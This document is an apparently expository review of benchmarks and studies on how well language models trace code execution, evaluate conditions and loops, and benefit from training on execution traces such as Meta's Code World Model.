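*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five existing languages that were designed to be strange and rarely appear in training data. Brainfuck has only eight commands, most of which move along a row of memory cells or change the number in one. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and programs in Shakespeare read like plays. GitHub had about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

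Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the full documentation of each language and had to write programs for 80 problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in the rare languages, solving nine problems in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and feedback from running its code. No model solved any of the problems in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples to the prompt improved scores by only 0.8 points on average.

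These languages are awkward as well as rare, so the results don't necessarily show that models can hardly program outside familiar languages. Adding two numbers in Brainfuck takes a loop that empties one cell into another, one unit at a time. A good programmer with a manual would also need a long time for the harder problems. The models had a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, and if their private reasoning counted towards it, some may have reached it before finishing.

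Also, the models were asked to write code, so their scores don't show whether they could have followed a finished Brainfuck program step by step. PLSemanticsBench better separates the effect of unfamiliar symbols from that of an awkward language, because its unknown symbols replace those of a simple C-like language. On short programs written in those symbols, even the older Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted every final value correctly.

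## Branches, loop limits and errors: where models misread exact conditions

Scores for whole programs measure how often a model makes mistakes, but not where it makes them. Conditions are a likely source, because they must be evaluated exactly. But a model that treats every `>=` as `>` goes wrong only when the two values are equal, and few researchers choose such inputs. A model can also take the wrong branch for other reasons, such as losing track of a variable, making an arithmetic mistake or misunderstanding the task.

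### One branch or one loop at a time

Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSense*, asked 14 models about single branches and loops in real software. They collected 744 projects in Python, C and Java, ran them on tests, and recorded the values of the variables. One of their Python functions, slightly shortened, reads a version number:

```python
def make_version_tuple(vstr):
    if vstr[0] == "v":
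        vstr = vstr[1:]
    components = []
    for component in vstr.split("+")[0].split("."):
        try:
            components.append(int(component))
        except ValueError:
            break
    components = tuple(components)
    return components
```

For the input `"v0.1.1"`, Roy and colleagues asked models how many times the loop runs (three) and what `components` contains after the second pass (0 and 1) and after the loop ends (0, 1 and 1). The models did best on the number of passes and had trouble with values after the loop. The researchers suspect this is because the code often states the count directly, as in `for i in range(100)`.

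The models did better when asked whether a given branch runs, but that question has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Some open models scored below 50 percent, perhaps because they favoured one answer whatever the condition was.

These scores are also weak evidence about exact limits, as the published example of a branch question shows. Its condition accepts years from 1900 to 9999, and the input is 1907, so changing `<=` to `<` would not change the answer. The models tested are also old by now, and the strongest is Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

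### Listing the lines that run

*CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) tests whether models can list every executed line in order, which rules out success by a lucky yes-or-no guess. The test covers 161 short Python programs with 1,083 inputs. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, traced every input correctly for only 47 percent of the programs. Its accuracy depended heavily on how many lines ran.

| Lines executed | Correct traces (%) |
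|---|---|
| 1–3 | 94 |
| 3–5 | 91 |
| 5–10 | 85 |
| 10–25 | 56 |
| 25–40 | 24 |
| More than 40 | 2 |

A small, constant error rate could explain much of this decline. A model that got each line right 96 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete about half of all 17-line traces and about a quarter of 32-line ones. It would still complete 9 percent of 60-line traces, so the longest runs may bring additional problems. Reasoning in writing before answering made almost no difference for Gemini, possibly because listing the executed lines is already a form of written reasoning.

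Beger and Dutta read ten traces from each of nine models and classified the first error in each. In 20 percent of the traces, the model's first error was to break a convention, for example by listing an `else:` line, which Python's tracing tool doesn't record as executed. The model skipped a statement in 16 percent, ran the body of an `if` without checking the condition in 8 percent, and left a loop too early in 4 percent. It evaluated a condition incorrectly in only 6 percent.

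Some of the skipped lines were themselves conditions. One program checks whether brackets match. In a shortened form, its loop is:

```python
depth = 0
for symbol in text:
    depth += 1 if symbol == "<" else -1
    if depth < 0:
        return False
```

On one input, six of the nine models left out the check `if depth < 0`, mostly when `depth` was zero or more and the check had no effect. A person explaining this loop might skip it too, and would still know what the function returns.

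### Finding an input for the other branch

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, added a reverse task. In the forward task, a model names the lines that run for a given input, in any order. In the reverse task, it changes the input so that a previously skipped branch runs. The benchmark has 445 such pairs. The table shows first-attempt accuracy, in percent, for three of the 13 models on functions from CRUXEval and on harder programs from PythonSaga.

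| Model | CRUXEval: forward | Reverse | Both | PythonSaga: forward | Reverse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |
| Grok-4 Reasoning | 85.6 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 55.3 | 93.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 29.8 |

The joint scores that Hasanov and colleagues recommend as a better measure of understanding are almost exactly what we would expect if success on one task were unrelated to success on the other. Multiplying Claude's two CRUXEval scores gives 86.7 percent, and its joint score was 87.6. The other five joint scores in the table are within one percentage point of the product of the two separate scores. If both tasks depended mainly on how well a model understood the program, success on one should have made success on the other more likely.

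The kinds of error suggest why it didn't. The researchers classified 734 mistakes made by the four strongest models. About a third were empty or incomplete answers, and another 30 percent were forward answers that included lines that can't run. Only 12 came from evaluating a condition wrongly.

A model can also understand a condition and still end up in the wrong branch. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on this function:

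```python
def f(text, value):
    ls = list(text)
    if ls.count(value) % 2 == 0:
        while value in ls:
            ls.remove(value)
    else:
        ls.clear()
    return ''.join(ls)
```

Claude had to change a program's input so that the body of the `while` loop would run. The original input was the text `abbkebaniuuwrzvr` and the letter `m`, which doesn't occur in it. Claude correctly worked out that it needed a letter that occurs a nonzero even number of times, but it picked `b`, which it counted four times. The text has only three, so the program goes to `else` and empties the list. The letters `a`, `r` and `u` each occur twice and would have worked.

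In another case, Claude needed a text with an empty line. It chose an `A` followed by a line break, expecting Python's `splitlines()` to return `A` and an empty line. The function returns only `A`, because a line break at the end doesn't start another line. Two line breaks would have worked. Claude did misjudge an exact boundary here, but in the rules of a library function rather than in a comparison.

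### A loop that never starts

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models predict the outputs of 427 Python programs. Each program had five ordinary inputs and five edge cases, such as empty strings, lists with one item, zeros and the largest numbers the program allows. The published counts imply that the models were wrong on 5.9 percent of the ordinary inputs and 10.8 percent of the edge cases.

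One failure involved the loop `for i in range(-11, 0, -1)`, where the three numbers are the start, the stop and the step. Python begins at the start and adds the step after each pass. When the step is negative, the loop runs only while `i` is greater than the stop.

| | Python | Claude Sonnet 4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −11 | −11 |
| Is −11 greater than 0? | No, so the loop ends | The loop runs anyway |
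| Later values | none | −10, −9, …, −1 |
| Number of passes | 0 | 11 |

The loop would produce Claude's sequence only if the step were +1 and the loop continued while `i` was less than 0. Programmers usually start loops that count down at a positive number, as in `range(11, 0, -1)`, which counts from 11 to 1 and also takes 11 passes. Claude may have applied this familiar pattern to the unusual numbers. That would fit the idea that models follow what code means only when it resembles ordinary code, though one example can't establish it.

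Such failures were uncommon among the 1,400 errors that Abdollahi and colleagues classified. About 6 percent were wrongly evaluated conditions, and another 9 percent were indexing errors, which include the `range` mistake. About 48 percent were computation errors, such as wrong sums or miscounted items.

Most of the additional errors on edge cases were also computation errors, which rose from 191 to 479, while wrongly evaluated conditions rose only from 35 to 54. This is probably because the edge cases include very large numbers and very long strings as well as empty inputs. The higher error rate is therefore poor evidence that the models misread limits, and the published figures don't separate the empty inputs from the very large or long ones.

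The researchers also took 439 failures caused by computation errors, gave the models the correct result of the step that had gone wrong, and had them continue. The models then got nearly 60 percent of the answers right. This supports the view that many wrong outputs start with an arithmetic error. But the correction also showed the models where their mistake was, and the researchers did not compare this with letting the models try again without it.

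Smaller models make similar mistakes. *CodeReasoner* (2025) reports that 47 of 50 failures occurred when the model simulated the run, not when it described the code. In one failure, the model assumed that the string `biec` contains an "a", so it entered a loop that should not have run.

### Eleven inputs for each program

A model that understands a program should get it right on every input. Spiess and colleagues tested this with 14 models and 684 functions from CRUXEval. They generated ten new inputs for each function by changing the original one automatically while keeping its type, so that a number stayed a number and a list stayed a list. Besides average accuracy, they measured the share of programs for which a model got every output right. Some of the results, in percent:

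| Model | Original input | Changed inputs | Programs with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4 | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |

The last column shows that GPT-5.2 got all ten outputs right for 56 percent of programs. If its errors were independent, its 79.6 percent accuracy on individual outputs would put that figure at only about 10 percent. Its errors therefore cluster in certain programs. In the programs where it made any mistake, it got a little under half of the outputs wrong, so it could usually predict what these programs do on some inputs but not on others.

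Spiess and colleagues also restructured the functions without changing what they do, by swapping the two sides of an operation, exchanging blocks of code, converting loops and inserting dead code. Separately, they replaced variable names with common names from unrelated projects. Most open models lost only a few points, though Nemotron 14B fell from 69 to 58 percent on the restructured code. GPT-5 Nano fell from 97 to 88 percent on restructured code and to 94 percent on renamed code.

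### Why GPT-5.2 fell from 99 to 76 percent

The full set of results suggests another explanation for why GPT-5.2 looks like the most fragile of the models. The "new prompt" in this table included instructions to track types and report errors. Spiess and colleagues instead conclude that even leading models lack robustness, and they treat the drop on changed inputs as a warning about the 99 percent result.

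| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, original prompt | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Changed inputs, original prompt | 79.6 | 99.4 |
| Original inputs, new prompt | 76.2 | 99.4 |
| Changed inputs, new prompt | 76.0 | 99.3 |
| Restructured code, original prompt | 76.4 | 95.8 |
| Renamed variables, original prompt | 75.8 | 98.4 |

GPT-5.2 scored 99 percent in one test and between 76 and 80 percent in all the others. With the new prompt, it did no better on the original inputs than on the changed ones. So changing the inputs does not make the task hard for it, and the result that needs explaining is the 99 percent score.

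The 76 to 80 percent probably comes from the settings. The researchers used each company's default settings, as many developers do. The default reasoning effort is "none" for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and "high" for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The researchers also instructed the models not to output any extra information, which ruled out written steps. It appears that GPT-5.2 had to answer at once while Gemini could reason at length.

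This would also explain why the small GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on changed inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano is a compressed model and that compression makes it more robust. A simpler explanation is that Nano belongs to an earlier release whose models normally reason before answering.

GPT-5.2 may have scored 99 percent on the original benchmark because it had memorised the public answers and recalled them only when the function, input and prompt all matched. That run might also have used different settings from the others. Either way, these figures don't show that Gemini 3 Pro understands code better than GPT-5.2 can. The obvious way to check is to repeat the tests with GPT-5.2's reasoning turned on. In the October 2026 benchmark of longer programs, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored half as much on short runs when its reasoning was set to minimal.

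### Errors that the prompt didn't mention

Some of the changed inputs made a function stop with an error, for example because the code tried to read past the end of a list. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases and tested the three strongest models on them. The table shows how often the models named the right error.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Prompt that mentions errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
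| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6 | 98.2 |

The researchers first told the models to complete a line of code with a plain value and gave two worked examples that both ended in a value, so an error message didn't fit the instructions. When they added a sentence about errors and a worked example that ended in an error, GPT-5.2's score rose by 66 points. Most of its earlier failures therefore occurred because they hadn't told it that the answer could be an error.

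The effect of the original wording varied by type of error. GPT-5.2 still named 83 percent of failed dictionary lookups, but only 25 percent of index errors, such as reading past the end of a list. It named 5 percent of type errors, which occur when code applies an operation to the wrong kind of value.

A model could also raise its score by predicting errors everywhere. Gemini 3 Pro didn't do this, since its score stayed at 99 percent on runs that finish normally. GPT-5.2 did to some extent. With the new prompt, it wrongly predicted an error in about 4 percent of the cases it had previously got right.

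The tests also included 36 inputs across 11 programs that caused infinite loops. With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64 percent of them, GPT-5 Nano 28 percent and GPT-5.2 none. These numbers are hard to interpret because the prompt gave the models no way to report an endless run, and an answer counted only if it contained a word such as "infinite". The larger termination test in *CWM* is better evidence that models can recognise infinite loops.

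### Counting the decisions in a run

Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions in each run. Every pass through a loop adds one, and so does each part of an `if` condition. For example, a loop that contains `if x > 5 and y < 3` adds three decisions per pass. The count can overstate the work a little, because Python doesn't evaluate `y < 3` when `x > 5` is false.

| Decisions in the run | Average accuracy of the 14 models (%) | Programs |
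|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 58.5 | 462 |
| 2–3 | 55.5 | 208 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 104 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 116 |
| 6–7 | 48.1 | 134 |
| 8–10 | 48.5 | 127 |
| 11–15 | 48.4 | 130 |
| 16–27 | 44.8 | 102 |
| More than 27 | 33.7 | 75 |

Accuracy barely changes between 4 and 15 decisions, though it should fall steadily if models had a fixed chance of misjudging each one. The groups also contain different programs, and runs with many decisions tend to be longer and to change more values. The overall association between the number of decisions and errors is weak. A randomly chosen wrong prediction involved more decisions than a randomly chosen right one about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no association.

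Gemini 3 Pro was the only model whose errors tended to fall on runs with fewer decisions rather than more. But it made only about 50 errors in more than 7,500 predictions, and they came from about 19 programs, so a few unusual functions could produce that pattern. It is safer to conclude that Gemini had almost no trouble with decisions in functions this short.

### Changing one operator

The closest thing to a direct test of whether models can tell `>` from `>=` comes from mutation testing, in which engineers make small changes to a program and check whether its tests fail. *STMutants* (2026) reports an experiment on programs for industrial machinery, which contain many comparisons and fixed numbers. The models detected between 86 and 94 percent of the changes, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both at 86.1 percent. They did much worse on a program whose behaviour depends on the machine's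 earlier cycles, which suggests that they found keeping track of state harder than reading a comparison. However, noticing that a change matters is easier than working out what the program returns exactly at the limit.

Some changes to a comparison make no difference at all:

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for x in items:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
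```

Changing `>` to `>=` here doesn't affect the result, because the program only replaces `best` with an equal number. If the function returned the position of the largest item, the same change would make it pick the last 7 in the list 3, 7, 7 instead of the first. A model that has only learned to assume that boundary changes affect the result would get the first case wrong.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examines mistakes that models made when judging whether such changes matter. In 37 cases the model misread language-specific rules, mainly for C operators such as `++`, which change a variable in the middle of an expression. Another 19 cases involved subtle equivalences, including boundary cases that the surrounding code makes harmless. Only 4 involved a reversed comparison, such as `<=` in place of `>=`. These are counts, not error rates,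 so reversed comparisons may have been less common in the test.

Models sometimes make off-by-one mistakes when they write code. A list with three items has positions 0, 1 and 2, so a loop over `range(len(items) + 1)` crashes on its fourth pass if it looks up each position. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that going out of bounds was the most common runtime failure in every programming language tested. This finding only ranks the failures that occurred, so it doesn't show that models get most limits wrong. It also leaves out loops that stop one item too early, because stopping early doesn't cause a crash.

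### Soft scores for sharp conditions

Neural networks compute with continuous numbers, whereas a comparison jumps from false to true. Perhaps models therefore represent conditions as a matter of degree. Suppose a model's probability of treating `x >= 5` as true followed this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 4.5)))

The number k determines how steep the curve is. With k = 2, p is 0.27 for x = 4, 0.73 for x = 5 and almost exactly 1 for x = 10, so the model would be reliable far from the limit but unreliable right next to it. With k = 10, p is already 0.993 for x = 5, so the model would rarely make a mistake on whole numbers. To handle `>` as well, it would have to move the middle of the curve from 4.5 to 5.5.

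The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Vasson and colleagues' probes often ranked original and edited code correctly but put both on the same side of the cut-off, which was part of the probe, not the model. Roy and colleagues found that, once given three examples, models predicted the rough range of a value better than the value itself. One DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters chose the right category 78 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random choice. But a range is easier to predict than an exact value under any explanation. The explanation makes predictions about how error rates change with the distance from a limit, but no published study seems to report this.

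There is much stronger evidence that too little room to work explains large differences between models. This evidence includes GPT-5.2's results and a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with the DeepSeek model built from it by training on reasoning. The DeepSeek model got 65 percent of the original outputs right, compared with 36 percent for Llama. Prompt wording explains most of GPT-5.2's failure to predict errors, and unclear conventions probably explain many of the mistakes in lists of executed lines.

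Among models that reason at length, arithmetic slips are the best-supported cause of errors. They made up nearly half of the errors that Abdollahi and colleagues classified, compared with 6 percent for wrongly evaluated conditions. Losing track of program state could explain why performance falls steeply as traces get longer in CoCoNUT and why models do poorly on stateful industrial programs, but longer runs also give a model more chances to make any other kind of mistake.

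A model can get a condition wrong because it misreads the comparison or because it has lost track of a value, as Claude did when it miscounted `b`. Researchers could tell these apart by asking for the values just before a condition as well as for its result. If a model answers that `x` is 5 and the limit is 5, but that `x >= 5` is false, it has misread the comparison. If it answers that `x` is 4 when it is really 5, the error came before the comparison.

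## Training on records of real runs

An execution trace shows the values of the variables just before each condition and the line that ran next. For example, it records what happens at `x >= limit` when both values are 5, which has to be inferred from source code alone. Developers can make as many traces as they like by running programs and recording every step. If models misread code because their training text rarely shows what code does, training on traces should help.

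### From answers to steps

The idea predates today's language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order, to predict what short Python programs print. It had about 2.5 million parameters and read one character at a time. The programs contained arithmetic, variables, conditions and simple loops, and the training examples included each program's output but none of the steps that produced it. The network did far better than chance, but the scoring was generous because the network received the correct earlier digits before predicting each new one, so an early mistake couldn't spoil the rest of the answer.

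In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 137 billion parameters to write each executed line and the resulting variable values into a "scratchpad" before answering. On simple computer-generated programs, this raised accuracy from 20 to 41.5 percent. On human-written programs, with only 374 training tasks, the model got 5 percent right with the scratchpad and 10 percent without it. The scratchpad results on human-written programs improved once the researchers added more execution traces to the training data.

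Later projects tried other kinds of records. CodeExecutor (2023) learned to write complete traces, and Rahmani explains that its developers got enough traces for training by automatically altering existing programs. NExT (2024) learned to explain code using data from real runs, which improved its repairs, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. SemCoder (2024) learned from plain-language descriptions of runs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that it explained its answers more soundly than most of the small models they tested.

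### Meta's Code World Model

In 2025, Meta applied the idea on a much larger scale with its Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters. A world model predicts how an action changes a system. For CWM, the action is running a line of Python and the system is the program's variables. *CWM* reports that the model's traces come from more than 120 million Python functions, from solutions to programming contests, and from the tests of over 21,000 versions of real software projects.

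CWM's traces alternate between the current variable values and the line that runs next. Here is how three steps of the counting function would look, without the markers that separate the parts:

```
{"items": "..", "limit": "..", "count": "..", "x": "5"}    if x >= limit:
{"items": "..", "limit": "..", "count": "..", "x": ".."}   count = count + 1
{"items": "..", "limit": "..", "count": "1",  "x": ".."}   for x in items:
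```

Two dots mean that a value hasn't changed since the previous step. To predict `count = count + 1`, the model has to work out that `5 >= 5` is true. With `>`, the comparison would be false and the `for` line would come next. So whenever a traced run compares two equal values like this, training directly penalises a model that confuses `>=` with `>`. How often such comparisons occur depends on the inputs, which Meta generated partly with a language model and partly by random variation.

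CWM was first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30 percent of it code. Traces were added for the next 5 trillion tokens, where they and recorded sessions of coding agents made up 30 percent of the data. The model was then trained on worked examples of instructions and reasoning, and finally on programming, software repair and mathematics through reinforcement learning.

To measure what each kind of data contributed, the researchers trained several 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the last trillion of their 7 trillion training tokens. They tested the models on CRUXEval, including its reverse task of finding an input that produces a given output, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. All figures are percentages.

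| Data in the last trillion tokens | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Plus code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Plus execution traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Plus sessions of coding agents | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on traces raised scores for predicting outputs on CRUXEval by 29 points, a large gain for a change to one seventh of the training. The gain was much smaller when the models had to infer an input from an output, and traces didn't help them fix more bugs. CRUXEval's short Python functions closely resemble the functions in the traces, so part of the 29-point gain comes from practice at nearly the same task.

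The full-sized CWM was better at tracing a program step by step than at predicting its result directly. It got 87.7 percent of CRUXEval outputs right when it wrote out the full trace, but 58.1 percent when it had to give the returned value immediately in the same format. It scored 66.6 percent when asked for the answer in the ordinary way, also without steps. It scored highest, 94.3 percent, when it reasoned freely in words, which took more than twice as many tokens as a trace. Before reinforcement learning, it scored higher with the full trace (87.3 percent) than with free reasoning (83.3 percent).

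### Why strings go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models*, by Rahmani, examines CWM's mistakes. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, the model got 85.0 percent of CRUXEval outputs right. Strings (pieces of text) made up 73 percent of the wrong answers but only 46 percent of the correct outputs in the benchmark. These figures imply that CWM got about 22 percent of string outputs wrong and about 7 percent of all others.

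To test whether strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani nested simple functions so that each worked on the result of the one before. CWM made no mistakes with five nested calls on seven other kinds of data: true-or-false values, the binary digits of numbers, ordinary arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries. For strings, Rahmani kept only functions that CWM usually got right on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. The bottom row of the table shows the accuracy to expect if each call independently had a 95.3 percent chance of being right.

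| Nested calls on strings | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM's accuracy (%) | 75 | 58 | 39 | 25 |
| Expected accuracy (%) | 91 | 87 | 82 | 79 |

So accumulated ordinary errors don't explain the decline. Rahmani attributes it to tokenization, which can put the same characters into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. One CRUXEval function splits the text `a-.-.b` wherever the separator `-.` occurs.

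| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `-.` | `-.` |
| `a-.-.b` | `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.`, `b` |

The separator is a single token on its own, but that token never appears when the longer text is tokenized. Python compares characters, finds the separator twice, and returns `a`, an empty string and `b`. CWM's answer was `a`, `-` and `b`. A model could have learned exactly what splitting does and still make this mistake, because its input tokens don't directly show where the separator is.

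This explanation is convincing for the separator, but the nested functions are weaker evidence for it. Several of the string functions go through a text character by character, and some make it longer. For example, putting a hyphen between all the letters nearly doubles the text's length. The functions for other data mostly do one small thing, such as doubling a number or adding a 0 to a list. The strings may therefore have been harder because they required more work. The perfect scores also come from only ten programs for each kind of data.

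Rahmani then rewrote the programs that CWM had got wrong, making hidden intermediate values visible and turning some searches for a single character into explicit loops. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose to 90.4 percent, but accuracy on programs with five nested string calls rose only from 25 to 28 percent. Since the rewriting left most string operations unchanged, we can infer little from this result about the role of tokens. A better test would train two models on the same traces, one that reads tokens and one that reads single characters.

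### Losing the place in a program

Rahmani's other main test was the S5 task described earlier, with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. CWM could write out the state after every line, which removes the theoretical obstacle, but its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 lines.

In the traces where CWM went wrong, it usually updated the variables correctly for the line it had written, but that line was not the next one in the program, so every later state was wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, so that the model had to work out only the values, it got 90 percent of the final states right after 128 steps. If its errors were independent and never cancelled out, that would mean about one wrong update in 1,200. The real rate may be somewhat higher, because two pairs of variables in the printed example start with equal values, and mixing up equal values does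 not make the state wrong.

These programs have no branches or loops, so the next line to run is always the next line on the page, and CWM only had to copy it. With up to 128 nearly identical lines, it lost track of which line it was on, possibly in part because its traces contain the text of each line but no line number. An interpreter avoids this problem by recording its position. The results don't establish that CWM is good at state but bad at control flow, because following a branch also requires evaluating the condition, which this test doesn't cover.

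In more ordinary code, the next line seems easier to predict than the values of variables. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained CWM further to imitate a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and jump ahead to a chosen point. The resulting model predicted the next state correctly more than 90 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it usually gave the right line but a wrong value for a variable. In the original CWM's traces on CRUXEval, lines and values were about equally reliable, with 96.5 percent of the lines and 96.9 percent of the states exactly right.

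These averages don't show how well the models handle conditions, because most lines in a program run right after the line above them. A model could always pick the wrong branch and still name most lines correctly. Researchers would need to score only the lines that run right after a condition, and to score separately the cases where the two compared values are equal.

One of Rahmani's examples does involve a real misunderstanding of a loop:

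```python
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

CWM ran out of tokens on this function, which Rahmani attributes to an endless loop over a growing list. But in Python, `numbers[index:]` makes a copy, so the loop stops after going through the original items, and the correct answer is a list of three numbers. CWM apparently treated the copy as the growing list itself. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in the earlier CRUXEval example, treating a growing list as fixed.

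### Predicting the next moment of a game

Scratch is a visual programming language in which children build games from coloured blocks. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) tested whether seven leading models could predict what happens in a Scratch program after an action such as a key press. In one example, a basket is at position 208 and a key moves it 40 steps to the right. The edge of the stage stops it at 240, so a model that only adds the numbers and answers 248 is wrong. The basket also catches an apple there, which raises the score and makes a penguin change its costume.

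Only 6 of the 496 recorded values change in this example, so a model that predicted no change would get 98.8 percent of them right. Lin therefore scored only changes, and gave credit when a model identified a value that changed and predicted its new value. The score, called F1, falls when a model misses a change or predicts one that did not occur.

The models scored between 0 and 30 percent on small test projects when they couldn't see the program. Seeing it improved every model's score by at least 22 percentage points, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 55.4 percent. Running the project in Scratch gives 100 percent. When the models correctly identified which value would change, they usually got the new value right too. Most of the remaining errors were changes they missed or invented, as one would expect if they had trouble working out which blocks of code an action triggers.

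The gap is real for these models on these tasks, but its size is uncertain. The score comes from 17 test cases, and the published percentages are consistent with only 33 changed values in total. The models also had to guess which of several hundred internal details counted as changes. All seven models scored zero on real projects, but Lin didn't show them the program there, so that result doesn't measure whether they can follow code. Lin prompted general models without training any of them on Scratch runs, and leaves open whether such training would close the gap.

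### Was text alone not enough?

A model needs some evidence of what code does, and training on traces supplies it efficiently. Beck and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model only on source code and traces in their debugger format. Without writing out intermediate steps, it correctly predicted 48 percent of CRUXEval outputs, and 58 percent when the prompt named the line that returns the result. Code Llama 34B, a model nearly 20 times as large and trained on ordinary code and text, predicted 46 percent, also without them.

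These results suggest that traces make learning more efficient, not that they are necessary. In Meta's experiment, the models without traces were stuck at about 45 percent after 7 trillion tokens, but nobody knows what they would have scored after 70 trillion. Ordinary training text also contains some of the same kind of evidence as traces, for instance in unit tests. With long reasoning, Qwen3 matched CWM on the termination test without CWM's training on program states.

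Models can also learn from execution by predicting outputs and getting feedback on whether the predictions were right. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, compared models trained with and without traces that another model had rewritten as plain explanations. The explanations raised the CRUXEval score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.5 to 75.5 percent. The researchers then trained both versions on harder programs using reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correctly predicted output. Afterwards, the version without the explanations scored 75.7 percent on one set of contest solutions, and the version with them scored 79.7 percent. The tests differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently learn much of the skill without seeing the intermediate steps. It still needed real outputs, so it didn't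 learn from text alone.

We can't settle the question by testing the strongest commercial models, because their developers don't publish their training data. A proper test would train text-only models on more and more data and check whether their accuracy levels off below that of trace-trained models. Current evidence supports the view that models learn less efficiently from text without traces, but it doesn't show that such text is insufficient.

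Traces are also text, so a model can learn shortcuts from them too. It could learn that a counter usually goes up by 1, or that the body of an `if` usually runs, without working out either from the code. When CWM wrote a reassignment that wasn't in the program, it produced a typical line in the wrong place. Other results are mixed. Rahmani cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that adding traces to human-written functions could make a model worse. Rahmani also cites Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, whose models wrote long, accurate traces but gained little at writing code. Trace-trained models therefore need the same tests as other models, with altered operators and inputs exactly at boundary values.

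Developers have kept adding traces to training data, but newer projects tend to record less of each run. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes 1.3 million traces in 14 programming languages, with 15 to 25 recording points per file, including at branches and loops. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes a similar method that turns selected moments of a run into written reasoning. Recording only some moments saves tokens and puts more weight on decision points, but the model then has to infer what happens in between.

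### When to run the code instead

Running a short program with a known input is almost always better than having a model trace it. A computer runs the program in a fraction of a second without mistakes, while CWM needs hundreds of tokens to trace a function of a few lines and gets about one in eight wrong.

Maimon and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses when it has to predict the results of running its code instead of seeing them. They trained CWM to write a solution to a contest problem, predict its output on the example tests, and revise the solution if the predicted output didn't match the expected one. The table shows the percentage of problems in two collections solved by this model, by a version that got no feedback, and by one that saw the results of real runs.

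| Feedback | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| The model's own predictions | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Real runs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted runs gave about half the benefit of real ones. The model needed the training to benefit from its predictions. Without it, the original CWM and Qwen3-32B solved fewer problems on their first attempt with the same procedure than when they answered directly, and Qwen3-32B's score on LiveCodeBench fell by 20 points. They often predicted the outputs wrongly or ignored the feedback.

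Prediction makes more sense when a run is slow, unsafe or impossible. Maimon and colleagues mention machine-learning experiments that take up to nine hours. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the results of such experiments from the program and a summary of the data. Beck and colleagues point to unfinished programs, which no interpreter can run. As the termination examples showed, some questions about a program require reasoning and can't be answered by running it.

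Even a perfect record of a run doesn't always help a model fix a program. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) took programs that models had repeatedly failed to repair and wrote the values from a real failing run next to each line. On BigCodeBench, a collection of practical programming tasks, the models then solved 299 of 1,014 tasks, compared with 227 when they started afresh the same number of times. The share of answers that repeated the same faulty code fell from 28 to 8 percent. On contest problems, starting afresh worked at least as well. The models solved 29 of 449 problems that way and 22 with the trace. Adnan and Kuhn's explanation is that a trace can expose a slip such as a wrong condition, but if the whole method is wrong, it only shows the program carrying out that method correctly.
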